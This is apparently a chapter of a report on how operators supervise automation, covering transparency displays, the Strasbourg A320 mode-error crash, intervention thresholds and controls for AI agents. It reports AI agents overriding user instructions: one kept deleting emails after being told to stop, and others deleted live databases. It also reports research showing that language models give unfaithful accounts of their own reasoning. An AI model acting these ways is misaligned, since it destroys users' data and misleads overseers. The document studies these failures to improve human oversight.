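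This ranking is based on the nature of the tasks, because experiments have not settled it. The National Academies found that studies of the subject vary widely in what they show operators, and that researchers still need to work out which information is most valuable in real time.

### Live displays and later explanations

Transparency is how much a machine shows of its present state, reasons and next actions while it works. An explanation usually comes afterwards and gives the logic behind an action or recommendation. The National Academies separate the two because transparency helps the operator follow what is happening now and anticipate what will happen soon, while an explanation improves the operator's mental model, or understanding of how the machine behaves and where it fails.

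For the turning airliner, a live display could draw the planned path and highlight the aircraft the software is avoiding. After the shift, the controller might read that the software assumes any aircraft without a recent position report is still on its last known course. That is too much to take in during the turn, but on the next shift the controller will know to watch aircraft with missing reports. A good mental model can't replace the display, though. A controller who knows that the software usually leaves wider margins near storms still needs the display to see whether it has done so tonight.

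Researchers disagree about how much information a live display should show. Some argue that as machines keep learning, operators' mental models of them will go out of date, so operators will depend more on what they can see at the moment. Others reply that busy operators cannot study a display and have to learn most of what they need in training, planning or debriefing. For any given task, the answer should depend largely on how much time the operator has. A controller with eight minutes can use an explanation that takes ten seconds to read, but a driver with five seconds cannot.

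Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, suggest a compromise for crewless ships supervised from shore. Software would estimate the operator's state and choose what to explain and when. The software would need a reliable sign that the operator is overloaded, and the experiments by Griffiths and colleagues gave conflicting results on whether people's own workload ratings provide one.

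### What is it doing? Mode errors and the Strasbourg crash

Many machines have several modes, in which the same input has different effects. A mode error occurs when someone gives an instruction that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The machine then works as designed, so no malfunction alarm sounds.

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit high ground near Mont Sainte-Odile while approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, lists 96 people on board, and the accident archive BAAA records 87 deaths. Both pilots were fairly new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours flying it.

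The A320's autopilot had two descent modes. The pilot set an angle in degrees in one, and a vertical speed in feet per minute in the other. In the usual account, given in the encyclopedia article *Air Inter Flight 148*, the crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees and set "33" while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. The autopilot then descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

At 140 knots, a plausible approach speed, an aircraft covers about 14,200 feet in a minute, so on a descent of 3.3 degrees it loses 14,200 × tan 3.3°, or about 820 feet. Entering the same two digits in the other mode makes the descent four times as steep.

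That fits the aircraft's descent. According to *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a synopsis by the German research group RVS, the aircraft left 5,000 feet at 11 nautical miles from the radio beacon and descended at 3,300 feet per minute instead of the normal 800. Two miles later it hit the mountain at 2,620 feet, where it should have been at 4,300. At that rate, the crew had about 43 seconds from the start of the descent to impact.

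However, the wrong mode is a good but unproven explanation of the crash, because the investigators never established how the autopilot came to descend so fast. According to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database, they thought the design of the controls for the vertical modes could have contributed, but they did not rule out a failure of the control panel itself.

The Commission of Investigation (1993) thought pilots were unlikely to notice from the symbols on the main flight display that they had confused the modes. Airlines taught pilots to enter an instruction on the control panel and then check both the instruction and its result on the main display. The commission therefore recommended showing the target speed or angle on the main display as well. It also wanted the control panel to show the value unambiguously, in the units pilots normally use.

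Long before that, the French aviation authority had warned airlines about the risk of confusing the modes. The commission endorsed the warning on 20 February 1992, a month after the crash, according to the Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations concerning the crew* (1993). The commission added that, to err on the side of safety, it had not limited its recommendations to demonstrable causes. The warning therefore isn't evidence that the crew confused the modes, though it was sensible either way.

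Software agents can produce mode errors too. A programmer may let an agent run the same "delete" command on a test database or on the live one. The programmer can tell what the agent is doing from the message "deleting 40,000 rows" only if it also names the database, in a place where the programmer will look before approving.

### Why is it doing that, and what comes next?

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, is the most widely used guide to what a display should contain. It sets out what an operator needs to see about the machine at each of the three levels of situation awareness (noticing, understanding and anticipating). The air traffic examples in the table are invented.

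| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions | Turning flight A left by ten degrees to pass behind flight B |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it has considered | A climb would bring flight A close to flight C |
| 3 | The outcomes it predicts, their likelihood and the uncertainty | The aircraft will pass six miles apart, give or take one mile |

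The three levels cover what the machine is doing, why, what comes next and the uncertainty involved. No separate level deals with where the machine stops working. Chen and colleagues also say that operators may not need all three levels. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, not the reasoning.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people who directed a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, software proposed a preferred plan and a backup. Every participant did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, outside information such as the commander's intent made the software's recommendation wrong.

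Showing people the software's reasoning along with the basic information increased correct acceptance of its plans by 11% and correct rejection by 12%, according to figures quoted by the National Academies. Also showing them what the software was unsure about increased correct acceptance by only another 2% but correct rejection by another 14%, so it mainly helped people catch the software's mistakes. They did not take longer to respond or report a higher workload.

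This is good evidence for showing reasons and uncertainty to someone weighing advice. It is weaker evidence about supervising a machine that acts by itself, because no plan in the experiment went ahead without a decision, and participants knew exactly when to look. The software was also wrong 37.5% of the time, which gives people a strong reason to study a display.

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, some of which involved supervision. In work with drones, awareness improved when the display showed an aircraft's past, present or projected path. In a nuclear control room simulation, operators reported better awareness when the system indicated which equipment had failed and why than when it indicated only what had failed. But reasons did not always help. When a small robot announced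 that it had seen an obstacle and was turning, adding "in order to avoid a collision" gave people no useful information.

All 17 experiments added information in steps, so it is hard to tell whether a benefit comes from the last item added or from the combination. The experiments also don't show whether Chen and colleagues are right that a person in a hurry can do without the reasoning, because no participant received predictions without it.

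### How sure is it?

A single confidence figure can hide several kinds of uncertainty. The National Academies describe four, which call for different responses. For the two converging airliners they might be:

- **Data:** one aircraft's last position report is 30 seconds old. The controller can ask the pilot for a new one.
- **Understanding:** the software isn't sure whether the aircraft has levelled off or is still climbing. The controller may know which height the pilot has clearance for.
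- **Prediction:** the wind may change the point where the paths cross. Waiting a minute will give a better forecast, if there is a minute to spare.
- **Decision:** the software can't tell whether a turn or a climb would work better. The controller can choose either.

"80% likely" tells the controller none of this, whereas a short label for the main source of doubt would.

Uncertainty also matters to an operator who may have to take over, because a drop in the machine's confidence can be an early warning. In a 2019 study by Kunze and colleagues, cited by the National Academies, people took over from automation more successfully when they could see how uncertain it was, but their workload rose. In other experiments, confidence displays changed how long people took to decide, and the effect depended on the display's format. Designers therefore have to time people using the actual display to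 know whether it fits the time budget.

An accurate display of uncertainty should sometimes make operators trust a machine less. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that showing more about an unreliable machine should lower trust in it. A vendor who reports that a new display increased users' trust therefore hasn't shown that the display is good. The vendor would need to show that people using it accept more of the right actions and reject more of the wrong ones.

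### Where does it stop working?

Many machines can't always recognise their own limits, so operators can't count on a warning. The National Academies ask for research on how to show that an AI system is near the edge of its abilities when the system can't detect this. In the meantime, operators have to rely on a mental model of the machine, and somebody has to give them an accurate one.

Designers can find many of the machine's limits before anyone uses it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) lists questions for doing this, three of which are especially useful for operators. Does the machine give the same answer when it gets the same input twice? Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output? Does performance fall gradually or suddenly when the machine meets cases slightly outside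 the range it was designed for?

Their invented example is software that recommends a landing order for aircraft. If small changes in arrival times keep reversing the order, the controller may stop reading the recommendations or follow them without understanding them. The software could instead change the order only when the gain is large enough. Larwood and colleagues offer a framework but no experiment, so there is no evidence yet that designers who use their questions find more faults. The questions are still better than asking only how accurate the machine is. A system that is 95% accurate everywhere could have the same average as one that is perfect in clear weather and very unreliable in fog, but the operator of the second needs to check for fog.

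People cannot easily guess a machine's limits from their experience of other people. Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, mention image software that labelled a flagpole as a person. Someone who can pick out a friend in a crowd would never make that mistake, so an operator who has seen the software succeed at harder recognition tasks has no reason to expect it. Holder and colleagues say that users tend to judge such errors very harshly. Users may therefore reject software that is better than they are at most of the task.

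They also warn that a vendor's trainers often use data polished for the demonstration, so users form a mental model only of how the machine behaves when it works. Users should see how it fails on data from their own workplace before they depend on it. This knowledge can go out of date if the system learns or receives updates, so operators need to hear about a change before their next shift with the machine, particularly if it now fails where it didn't before.

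### Does seeing more make operators better?

On balance, the research favours transparency, but less strongly than its popularity suggests. In the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, nine experiments measured situation awareness. None found that transparency reduced it, though several found no improvement. Only two of the 17 experiments found a higher workload. Performance usually improved when people had to accept or reject a proposal. But the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people, and 12 of the experiments used students or other non-experts. Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies did not establish that transparency improves performance on average, but ten mixed studies may be too few to detect an effect.

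Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators in three experiments covered by the review. When information about automatic controllers appeared next to the equipment they controlled, operators responded faster to disturbances, noticed more deviations and reported less workload. In a later experiment, an automatic agent ran the whole plant and its activities appeared on separate displays. Operators with those displays noticed fewer deviations in the process and made fewer checks. The agent and the task were also different, so the position of the information may not be the cause, but it is a plausible one because an operator studying the agent's display isn't looking at the plant.

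Live transparency generally helps only an operator who is looking at the display. In the Tempe crash, even a perfect dashboard account of the system's uncertainty would not have helped the operator, who was looking at a phone. A display cannot solve the monitoring problems Bainbridge described, but it can help an operator understand the situation faster after looking up.

People may look at the information they are given without examining it closely. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people each chose between two unmanned vehicles in 120 missions, with advice from a program. Everyone saw how the program had scored the vehicles. Half also saw which hazards it had included in each score and how much it had added or subtracted for each one. If the program overlooked a thunderstorm, the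 storm's symbol was missing from their chart, so they could find the error by comparing the chart with the map.

| | Less information | More information |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly accepted advice and judged its accuracy | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Rejected wrong advice from the program that was 90% reliable | 67% | 65% |

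The extra information made people faster and better at using good advice, but did not help them reject bad advice. Among people who saw more information, those with a 65% reliable program rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations, while those with a 90% reliable program rejected 65%. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the more reliable program scrutinised the display less, which would be a case of the automation conundrum. But the study did not track where people looked. The evidence for the difference is also fairly thin, because people with the 90% reliable program saw at most 12 missions with an error, and the broader statistical test found no significant interaction between reliability and transparency.

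The more reliable program was probably still better. If every error had led to a wrong recommendation, people would have accepted wrong advice in about 10% × 35% = 3.5% of missions with the more reliable program and 35% × 24% = 8.4% of missions with the less reliable one. Even when a display makes errors visible, designers still need to measure how many of them people notice.

Other experiments with similar tasks give mixed results. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people checked the automation less when it was more transparent, and their decisions were no more accurate. The paper counts the reduced checking as a benefit because people also decided faster. That is reasonable if the display does part of the checking for them, but it could be dangerous if the display is wrong in the same way as the advice. In *Calibrating reliance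 on automated advice*, transparency did improve accuracy, but there was no further benefit from telling people whose trust was inappropriate to slow down and check carefully.

Transparency may also help some operators more than others. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports that transparency made people more accurate if they were good at controlling their attention, but did not help those who weren't. A designer who tests a display on a few enthusiastic experts could therefore overestimate how much it will help tired operators on a night shift.

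Transparency can also add work. One experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues found higher workload, apparently because people had to read more text, and another found that people looked at the displays for longer. Gegoff and colleagues think their display reduced workload because it used icons and charts.

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a recent Army report, seems to provide much stronger evidence of a cost, but it has a problem. In the study, 24 Army aviators did four cockpit-like tasks at once while automation took over some of the tasks. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the automation's estimate of the aviators' workload and the thresholds at which it would act. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and reduced awareness, and they recommend hiding such information by default in demanding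 phases of flight.

The averages in the study's table do not support this well. Aviators rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 both with and without the panel. With it, they scored better on multitasking (about 0.80 against 0.63, after undoing the reversed scoring) and on anticipating what would happen next (0.63 against 0.29). Only their comprehension was somewhat worse, at 0.70 against 0.78. Either the table or the interpretation must have some of the directions wrong. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for or against hiding information from pilots.

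Explanations can also persuade people to accept advice they should reject. The National Academies cite experiments in which explanations increased trust or reliance even though they contained no meaningful new information. One reason is that people judge an explanation partly by its style, so someone who talks like a pilot gets some of the trust due to a pilot, whatever they say. Users can correct for this by following the reasoning, but that takes time and may require more expertise than they have.

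### Can a language model explain itself?

Style matters even more with language models, which can produce fluent descriptions of their reasons and actions. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, explained a conclusion by listing the rules it had applied. The list didn't always include what a doctor wanted to know, but it recorded how the program had reached its conclusion. A language model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation matches the computation behind the answer.

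*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, a 2025 Anthropic paper, tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. The models were given multiple-choice questions, some with a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and apparent care don't show that an account is complete.

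Another Anthropic paper from 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out the last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when the researchers asked how it had reached that answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the one, instead of the method it had used.

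Newer models may well give more accurate accounts than these, and even an incomplete account can help by revealing a misunderstanding or mentioning a file the user had forgotten. But a user can't tell a true account from a false one by reading it. This also applies to an agent's plans.

It is safer to treat the account as a list of claims to check against something that the model did not write. For a coding agent, that might work as follows:

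| Question | What the agent reports | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | It changed only the invoice template | The version-control record of every changed file |
| Why? | The old library had a security flaw | The public notice of the flaw |
| What will it do next? | It will only read the database | Whether its password allows it to write |
| How sure is it? | The new code works | The results of tests that the user runs |
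| Where does it stop working? | It can handle invoices in any currency | A trial on awkward invoices with known totals |

Actions are much easier to check than reasons. The user can confirm from the public notice that the flaw exists, but not that the agent replaced the library because of it. If the reason matters, for example because the agent will make the same choice in a hundred other projects, the user can run the agent again on a copy of the project without the flaw. If it still replaces the library, the flaw was probably not the reason. Because language models can give different answers to the same input, the user should run both versions several times before drawing a conclusion.

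## Deciding whether and when to intervene

An operator who can see what a machine is doing still has to decide whether to intervene. *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999) distinguishes an anomaly from an exception. An anomaly is abnormal or unexpected behaviour in the process, such as two airliners on converging paths. An exception is a judgement that the software or other people in charge of the process are not coping with an anomaly, or soon won't be. If air traffic software has already started a turn that will separate the airliners, there is an anomaly but no exception, and the controller can leave it alone. If the software is turning one of them towards a third aircraft, there is an exception.

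An instrument can detect many anomalies by measuring a distance or a temperature. Recognising an exception is harder, because the operator has to predict what the machine will do next and whether that will be enough.

In management by exception, a supervisor deals only with exceptions. The idea comes from business, where in 1911 the engineer Frederick Taylor advised that managers should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already pointed out the unusually good and bad results. In the 1970s, researchers on supervisory control gave the assistant's job to a computer. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. An agent earns autonomy one skill at a time, partly by needing few corrections, until a person intervenes only when exceptions arise. One danger is that the correction rate can also be low because reviewers have stopped checking the agent's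 work.

### An aircraft without a radio

In the 1990s, aviation planners wanted pilots to choose their own routes and keep their own distance from other traffic, while controllers handled the exceptions. No such system existed, so Dekker and Woods wrote mock pages from its future handbooks, taught the rules to working professionals and gave them incidents to solve. The group they describe in most detail had four controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot.

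The group looked at a static radar picture of two crossing streams of traffic. One aircraft began to transmit the code for a radio failure, and its altitude reports stopped. It had last reported 33,000 feet and had just started to climb. It was bound for its airline's home base and might continue there or land at the nearest suitable airport.

The participants first looked for more evidence. They disagreed about where the pilot would go. One controller suggested asking the airline's dispatchers, who might be able to tell from the engine settings whether the aircraft was climbing, but another objected to the amount of coordination this would take. They then considered a series of interventions, each weaker than the one before:

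1. Take direct control of all incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. The others thought this would cause "a mad scramble" and perhaps twice the necessary spacing.
2. Leave the pilots in charge but have them announce every manoeuvre. A busy controller could not listen to all the messages.
3. Take control of only the aircraft at the front. Those behind would still be choosing their own paths, and the mixture might bring aircraft together.
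4. Warn everyone about the silent aircraft. Nobody could say what it was going to do, so the warning would not help much.

Finally, one controller asked whether they had to do anything, and another pointed out that the incoming pilots could see the silent aircraft on their collision-avoidance displays. But the failure might also have affected the equipment those displays rely on.

Dekker and Woods conclude that the controllers faced three linked choices: when to intervene, how broadly (how many aircraft to control) and how deeply (how much authority to take from each pilot). A controller who intervenes early does not yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, so has to intervene broadly, which delays traffic and may overload the controller. By waiting, the controller learns which aircraft matter but has time to give detailed orders to only a few of them. Dekker and Woods call this a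 double bind and doubt that training or experience can remove it. The group did not agree on any of the three choices.

The study is better evidence of how the problem is structured than of how often controllers would fail. Its six participants had only just learned the rules and had no time limit. A time limit would have left them less time to gather evidence, but it might also have forced a decision. A controller working alone also would not need anyone else's agreement. But the other incidents that Dekker and Woods staged, including thunderstorms and a loss of cabin pressure, showed the same link between the three choices.

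### How likely must trouble be?

Doctors face a similar decision about whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for this in 1975. As *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents it, a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not.

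The rule can be adapted for an operator who is watching a machine. Let p be the probability that the trouble is real, C the cost of an unneeded intervention, L the loss at stake and s the chance that intervening still works. If the trouble is real, intervening saves s × L on average. If it isn't, intervening costs C. Intervening is therefore worthwhile when

p × s × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

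p > C ÷ (C + s × L)

Suppose an unneeded intervention causes a loss of 50 and unprevented trouble causes a loss of 1,000. If intervening always works, the operator should intervene whenever the probability of real trouble is above 50 ÷ 1,050, or 4.8%. If it works only 20% of the time, the threshold rises to 50 ÷ 250, or 20%.

This assumes that C applies only when the intervention was unnecessary. If stopping the machine costs 50 whether or not the trouble is real, the threshold becomes C ÷ (s × L), which gives 5% and 25%. Djulbegovic and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for treatments that harm both sick and healthy people.

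Designers weigh the same kinds of consequences when they allocate a task beforehand, but here they apply to one case that is already under way. Few operators could do the calculation during an incident, but designers can do it in advance and turn the result into a simple instruction, such as "stop the pump at the first suspicion" or "don't stop the reactor unless you are nearly sure".

The threshold for intervening can vary widely. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly. By contrast, they want to be almost certain that a patient has cancer before they start chemotherapy. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* points out that the threshold can also change for a single patient, because withholding treatment does more harm as the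 patient gets sicker.

A mistaken intervention can be as bad as the trouble it was meant to prevent. In 1988 the crew of the US Navy ship *Vincennes* could not tell whether an approaching aircraft was military or civil. Waiting would have brought more evidence, but also more danger if the aircraft was hostile. The commander had it shot down, and it turned out to be an airliner. When the harm from a mistaken intervention (C) is as large as the loss from the trouble itself (L), the threshold for intervening is a 50% probability of trouble, even if intervening is certain to work.

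### Why waiting is so difficult

As an operator waits, they gather more evidence, but intervening usually becomes less likely to work, which raises the threshold for intervening. The next table uses the same costs as before, 50 and 1,000. The operator's estimates in the last column are invented.

| Minutes since the first sign | Chance that intervening works | Threshold | Operator's estimate of p |
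|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.8% | 3% |
| 1 | 80% | 5.9% | 5% |
| 2 | 60% | 7.7% | 7% |
| 3 | 40% | 11.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 16% |

The operator's estimate increases fivefold in four minutes but never reaches the threshold for intervening. An operator who follows the rule will therefore watch the situation get worse and never intervene.

Operators should sometimes check before intervening. Djulbegovic and colleagues limit the medical threshold to cases in which no further test is available, and an operator can often check something first. Suppose p is 10% and intervening now is certain to work. Acting immediately has an expected loss of 0.9 × 50 = 45, all from unneeded interventions. A one-minute check would show for certain whether intervention is needed, but the delay would reduce the chance of success to 80%. The expected loss would then be 0.1 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 20, so it is better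 to check, even though 10% is well above the threshold. Checking stops being worthwhile if the delay would reduce the chance of success below 55%.

People don't seem to adjust well to how fast a situation is deteriorating. In *Decision making in a dynamic task environment* (Kerstholt, 1992), 20 students watched a graph of an imaginary runner's fitness. A third of the declines had a physical cause, such as dehydration, and the runner would collapse without the right treatment. In the other declines, the runner would recover unaided. Students could ask for information about the cause, but asking and treating both took time, and the student who lost the least time would win a bonus.

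Each runner's fitness started at 100 and fell by half a point, one point or two points a second. Students should have started asking for information at a higher level of fitness when the decline was faster, but they started at about the same level each time. They worked faster when the decline was faster, taking 7.8 seconds from receiving the information to giving the treatment in the fastest decline, compared with 12.7 in the slowest. But more runners still collapsed when the decline was fast, mostly while the student was asking for information. In a second experiment, where students could save money directly, they started earlier when the decline was faster, but their performance deteriorated just as much.

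*The effect of information costs on strategy selection in dynamic tasks* (Kerstholt, 1996) describes a consistent finding that people prefer to gather information before acting, even when acting immediately would give better results. When information cost more, participants waited longer before requesting it. Practice alone does not reliably correct this preference. Kerstholt (1994) found that training without instructions on how to approach the task did not lead people to the best strategy.

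An alarm can relieve the operator of watching for trouble, but an alarm with a fixed threshold has the same weakness as the students. In the example with costs of 50 and 1,000, an alarm set to sound when the probability of trouble reaches 10% would sound too late at the start, when acting is worthwhile at 4.8%, and too early after four minutes, when acting is worthwhile only above 20%. Designers could improve the alarm by making its threshold depend on the time remaining. But the alarm would also have to predict whether the machine would handle the problem, which is the difficult part of recognising an exception.

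Dekker and Woods also object that such alarms transfer all the work from the machine to the person at once. Much like Bainbridge, who wanted automation to report unusual corrections, they would prefer the machine to report continuously how much effort it needs to keep things on target. They did not test this proposal, but it would give an operator time to investigate before having to decide.

Some robotics researchers set the threshold according to how often people have time to help. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a method called ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or looks likely to end in failure, with thresholds set from a budget of interventions. This keeps the workload manageable, but the budget reflects people's time rather than the potential loss, so when more goes wrong than usual, more of the situations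 that need help will go without it.

### Smaller interventions

Deciding whether to intervene can be easier when operators have a less drastic option than taking over. Users of software agents often don't have one. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed 695 incidents from two public databases and found that users could hand over authority easily but had few ways to limit it afterwards. The controls that did work were often outside the product. When an alignment director at Meta saw an agent deleting emails from her inbox, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued until she went to her computer and ended the program. By then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

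The table lists six options, roughly in order of how much control the operator takes. Asking a question is often the best place to start, although it is not strictly an intervention because it does not change what the machine does.

| Option | With air traffic software | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Find out why flight A is turning | Find out which database it is using |
| Slow | Require a 30-second wait before each turn | Let it change one file at a time |
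| Restrict | Forbid turns towards the thunderstorm | Make the database read-only |
| Pause | Hold all new instructions | Stop it before the next command and keep its work |
| Correct | Change a left turn to a right turn | Undo one change or edit the plan |
| Take over | Separate the aircraft by radio | Write the rest of the code |

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that companies' security software should be able to pause an agent, narrow its permissions, refer a decision to a person, and modify, defer or roll back an action, as well as allow or deny it. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) distinguishes the authority to interrupt a robot from the authority to control it directly.

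*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme, with six levels of intervention ordered by how much planning they require. Pausing the machine and letting it resume requires the least. The next two levels are taking detailed control for a while and temporarily changing the data, limits or rules the machine uses. The higher levels are experiments to see how the machine responds, changes that take effect later, and changes that affect several processes at once.

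In this scheme, taking over requires less planning than changing a rule. A driver who sees that an automatic parking system is about to steer the car over tree roots can take the wheel. To change the system's minimum distance from obstacles, the driver has to predict what the car will do with the new setting. An operator in a hurry may therefore take over even when a smaller intervention would be enough. Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions and did not test them in experiments.

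A smaller intervention can have a much lower threshold. If pausing an agent costs 5 and has a 50% chance of preventing a loss of 1,000, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of trouble is above 5 ÷ 505, or about 1%. Pausing can also stop the situation from getting worse while the operator investigates. But pausing only works if the process can wait. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, and a database may be unusable if an agent pauses halfway through converting it. The controllers in Dekker and Woods's study thought that controlling only some of the aircraft could be more dangerous than controlling none.

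Restrictions work best when the agent cannot ignore them. An agent made by Replit deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues describe a ban typed into a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others. Giving the agent a password that only allows reading prevents it from using that password to change the database.

In 60 of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of these, the agent was working largely on its own. The counts include only reported incidents, so they do not show how common such failures are. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. A stop button would not have helped a person who needed longer than that to understand what was happening. A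 system that keeps deleted data for 30 days would have made the deletion reversible, but designers have to build this in beforehand.

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded when people step in of their own accord. Twenty people each did 20 tasks, such as finding a flight or buying something, with an agent that operated websites. They intervened when the agent made a mistake, got stuck in a loop or ignored a requirement such as a maximum price. Some realised they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing another. Some stopped the agent in advance because they feared a mistake they could not undo.

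Guo and colleagues used software to sort the participants into four groups, a number they chose in advance rather than found in the data. One group hardly ever intervened. Another intervened rarely and late, and then usually finished the task themselves. A third took turns with the agent throughout, and a fourth made short, early corrections and handed control back. The fourth group shows that people can intervene without taking over the rest of the task.

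Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict when a user would intervene, so that the agent could ask at that moment. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. However, the models learned when people do intervene rather than when they should, so if users tend to overlook a certain kind of error, the agent will probably not ask about it.

### When an agent's errors come in clusters

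A single error may be harmless in itself but still be a reason to expect more. A coding agent that misreads a test result may edit the wrong file, and the output of that edit may then mislead it further. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, a method from statistics for events that make further events more likely. Its basic idea is:

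current error rate = baseline rate + a contribution from each past error that fades with time

Suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour. Each error raises the rate by three an hour, and that increase halves every ten minutes. After a long quiet period, the chance of an error in the next ten minutes is 15%. Immediately after two errors in quick succession, it is 59%. If half an hour then passes without an error, it falls to 23%. An operator who intervenes when the chance is above 30% should take over after the two errors and could hand back control half an hour later.

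Yan and colleagues found some evidence that real errors cluster. They labelled errors in 163 recorded sessions of coding agents working on five software projects. In one session, an agent looked for a script in the wrong place although an earlier search had found it, and later reported that a setup step was missing although it had read the code containing that step. A model that used past errors predicted the next ones better than a model that did not, both in 78 sessions set aside for testing and in 950 test runs in which agents had to pursue a goal within constraints. The improvement in the 950 runs was modest, roughly equivalent to assigning each failure a 15% higher probability.

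Yan and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory. Their labels are provisional, and the 78 test sessions contained only 52 errors. Clustering also does not prove that one error causes another, because a difficult task could produce several independent errors. If the agent is building on a false claim, the operator may only need to correct the claim or restart the agent with a clean record. If the task is beyond the agent, the operator should probably do it instead. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting errors in a model's earlier work made its later steps less accurate, but not when the model reasoned at length before answering. Errors may therefore spread less in newer agents.

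The advice about when to take over comes from a simulation, not from these records. In it, a supervisor either leaves a project to an AI or directs the work with the AI's help, with penalties for human time, checking and each handover. Yan and colleagues trained a program to choose between the two, and it did better than leaving everything to the AI or keeping a person in charge throughout. In one example, the program became more likely to take over after errors and to hand back control during quiet periods.

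The best division of work depended heavily on how strongly errors triggered more errors. When the simulation began with the AI in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time with this effect at half its normal strength, 46.4% at normal strength and 73.6% at one and a half times normal strength. The cost of human work mattered as much. Raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times its normal level reduced the person's share of the time in charge from 76.0% to 13.7%. A company would have to measure both quantities for its own agents before using such a model to set a rule.

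The simulation also assumes that checking makes errors spread less and that the supervisor sees each error promptly, but people who watch agents often notice errors late or not at all. The model doesn't cover an emergency stop either, because the supervisor can only make a handover more or less likely in the next moment. Its general advice is still sensible. Two errors in ten minutes deserve more concern than two in a week, and an operator who has fixed an error should keep watching closely for a while before handing back control.

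### Overriding a machine that was right

Operators can also do harm by intervening when the machine is doing the right thing. If the machine is very reliable, most disagreements with it will be mistakes by the operator, even if the operator is quite good. Suppose a machine is wrong in 2% of cases, and the operator objects to 80% of its wrong actions and 10% of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, the operator will object correctly 16 times and mistakenly 98 times, so only 14% of the objections will be correct.

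Whether the operator should override the machine depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If an unneeded override causes a loss of 50 and a missed failure causes a loss of 1,000, the threshold for overriding is 4.8%. The 14% probability is well above that, so the operator should override the machine, even though the override will be unnecessary six times out of seven. If a mistaken override could be as disastrous as a missed failure, the threshold is at least 50%, and the operator should leave the machine alone without much stronger evidence. This helps explain why airlines train pilots to follow collision-avoidance advice at once, although pilots can sometimes see things that the equipment cannot detect.

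People can also leave an override in place after the reason for it has passed. Herrmann describes truck drivers who switch off their emergency braking assistant because it brakes unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just in front of them. Some then forget to switch it back on and drive on without its protection. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the assistant for a fixed time, after which it comes back on and signals this to the driver. This seems a better design than an off switch for any safety system that people have good reason to suspend briefly. If drivers press the button at every motorway entrance, the manufacturer should change how the assistant behaves there.

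### Pressure to let the machine run

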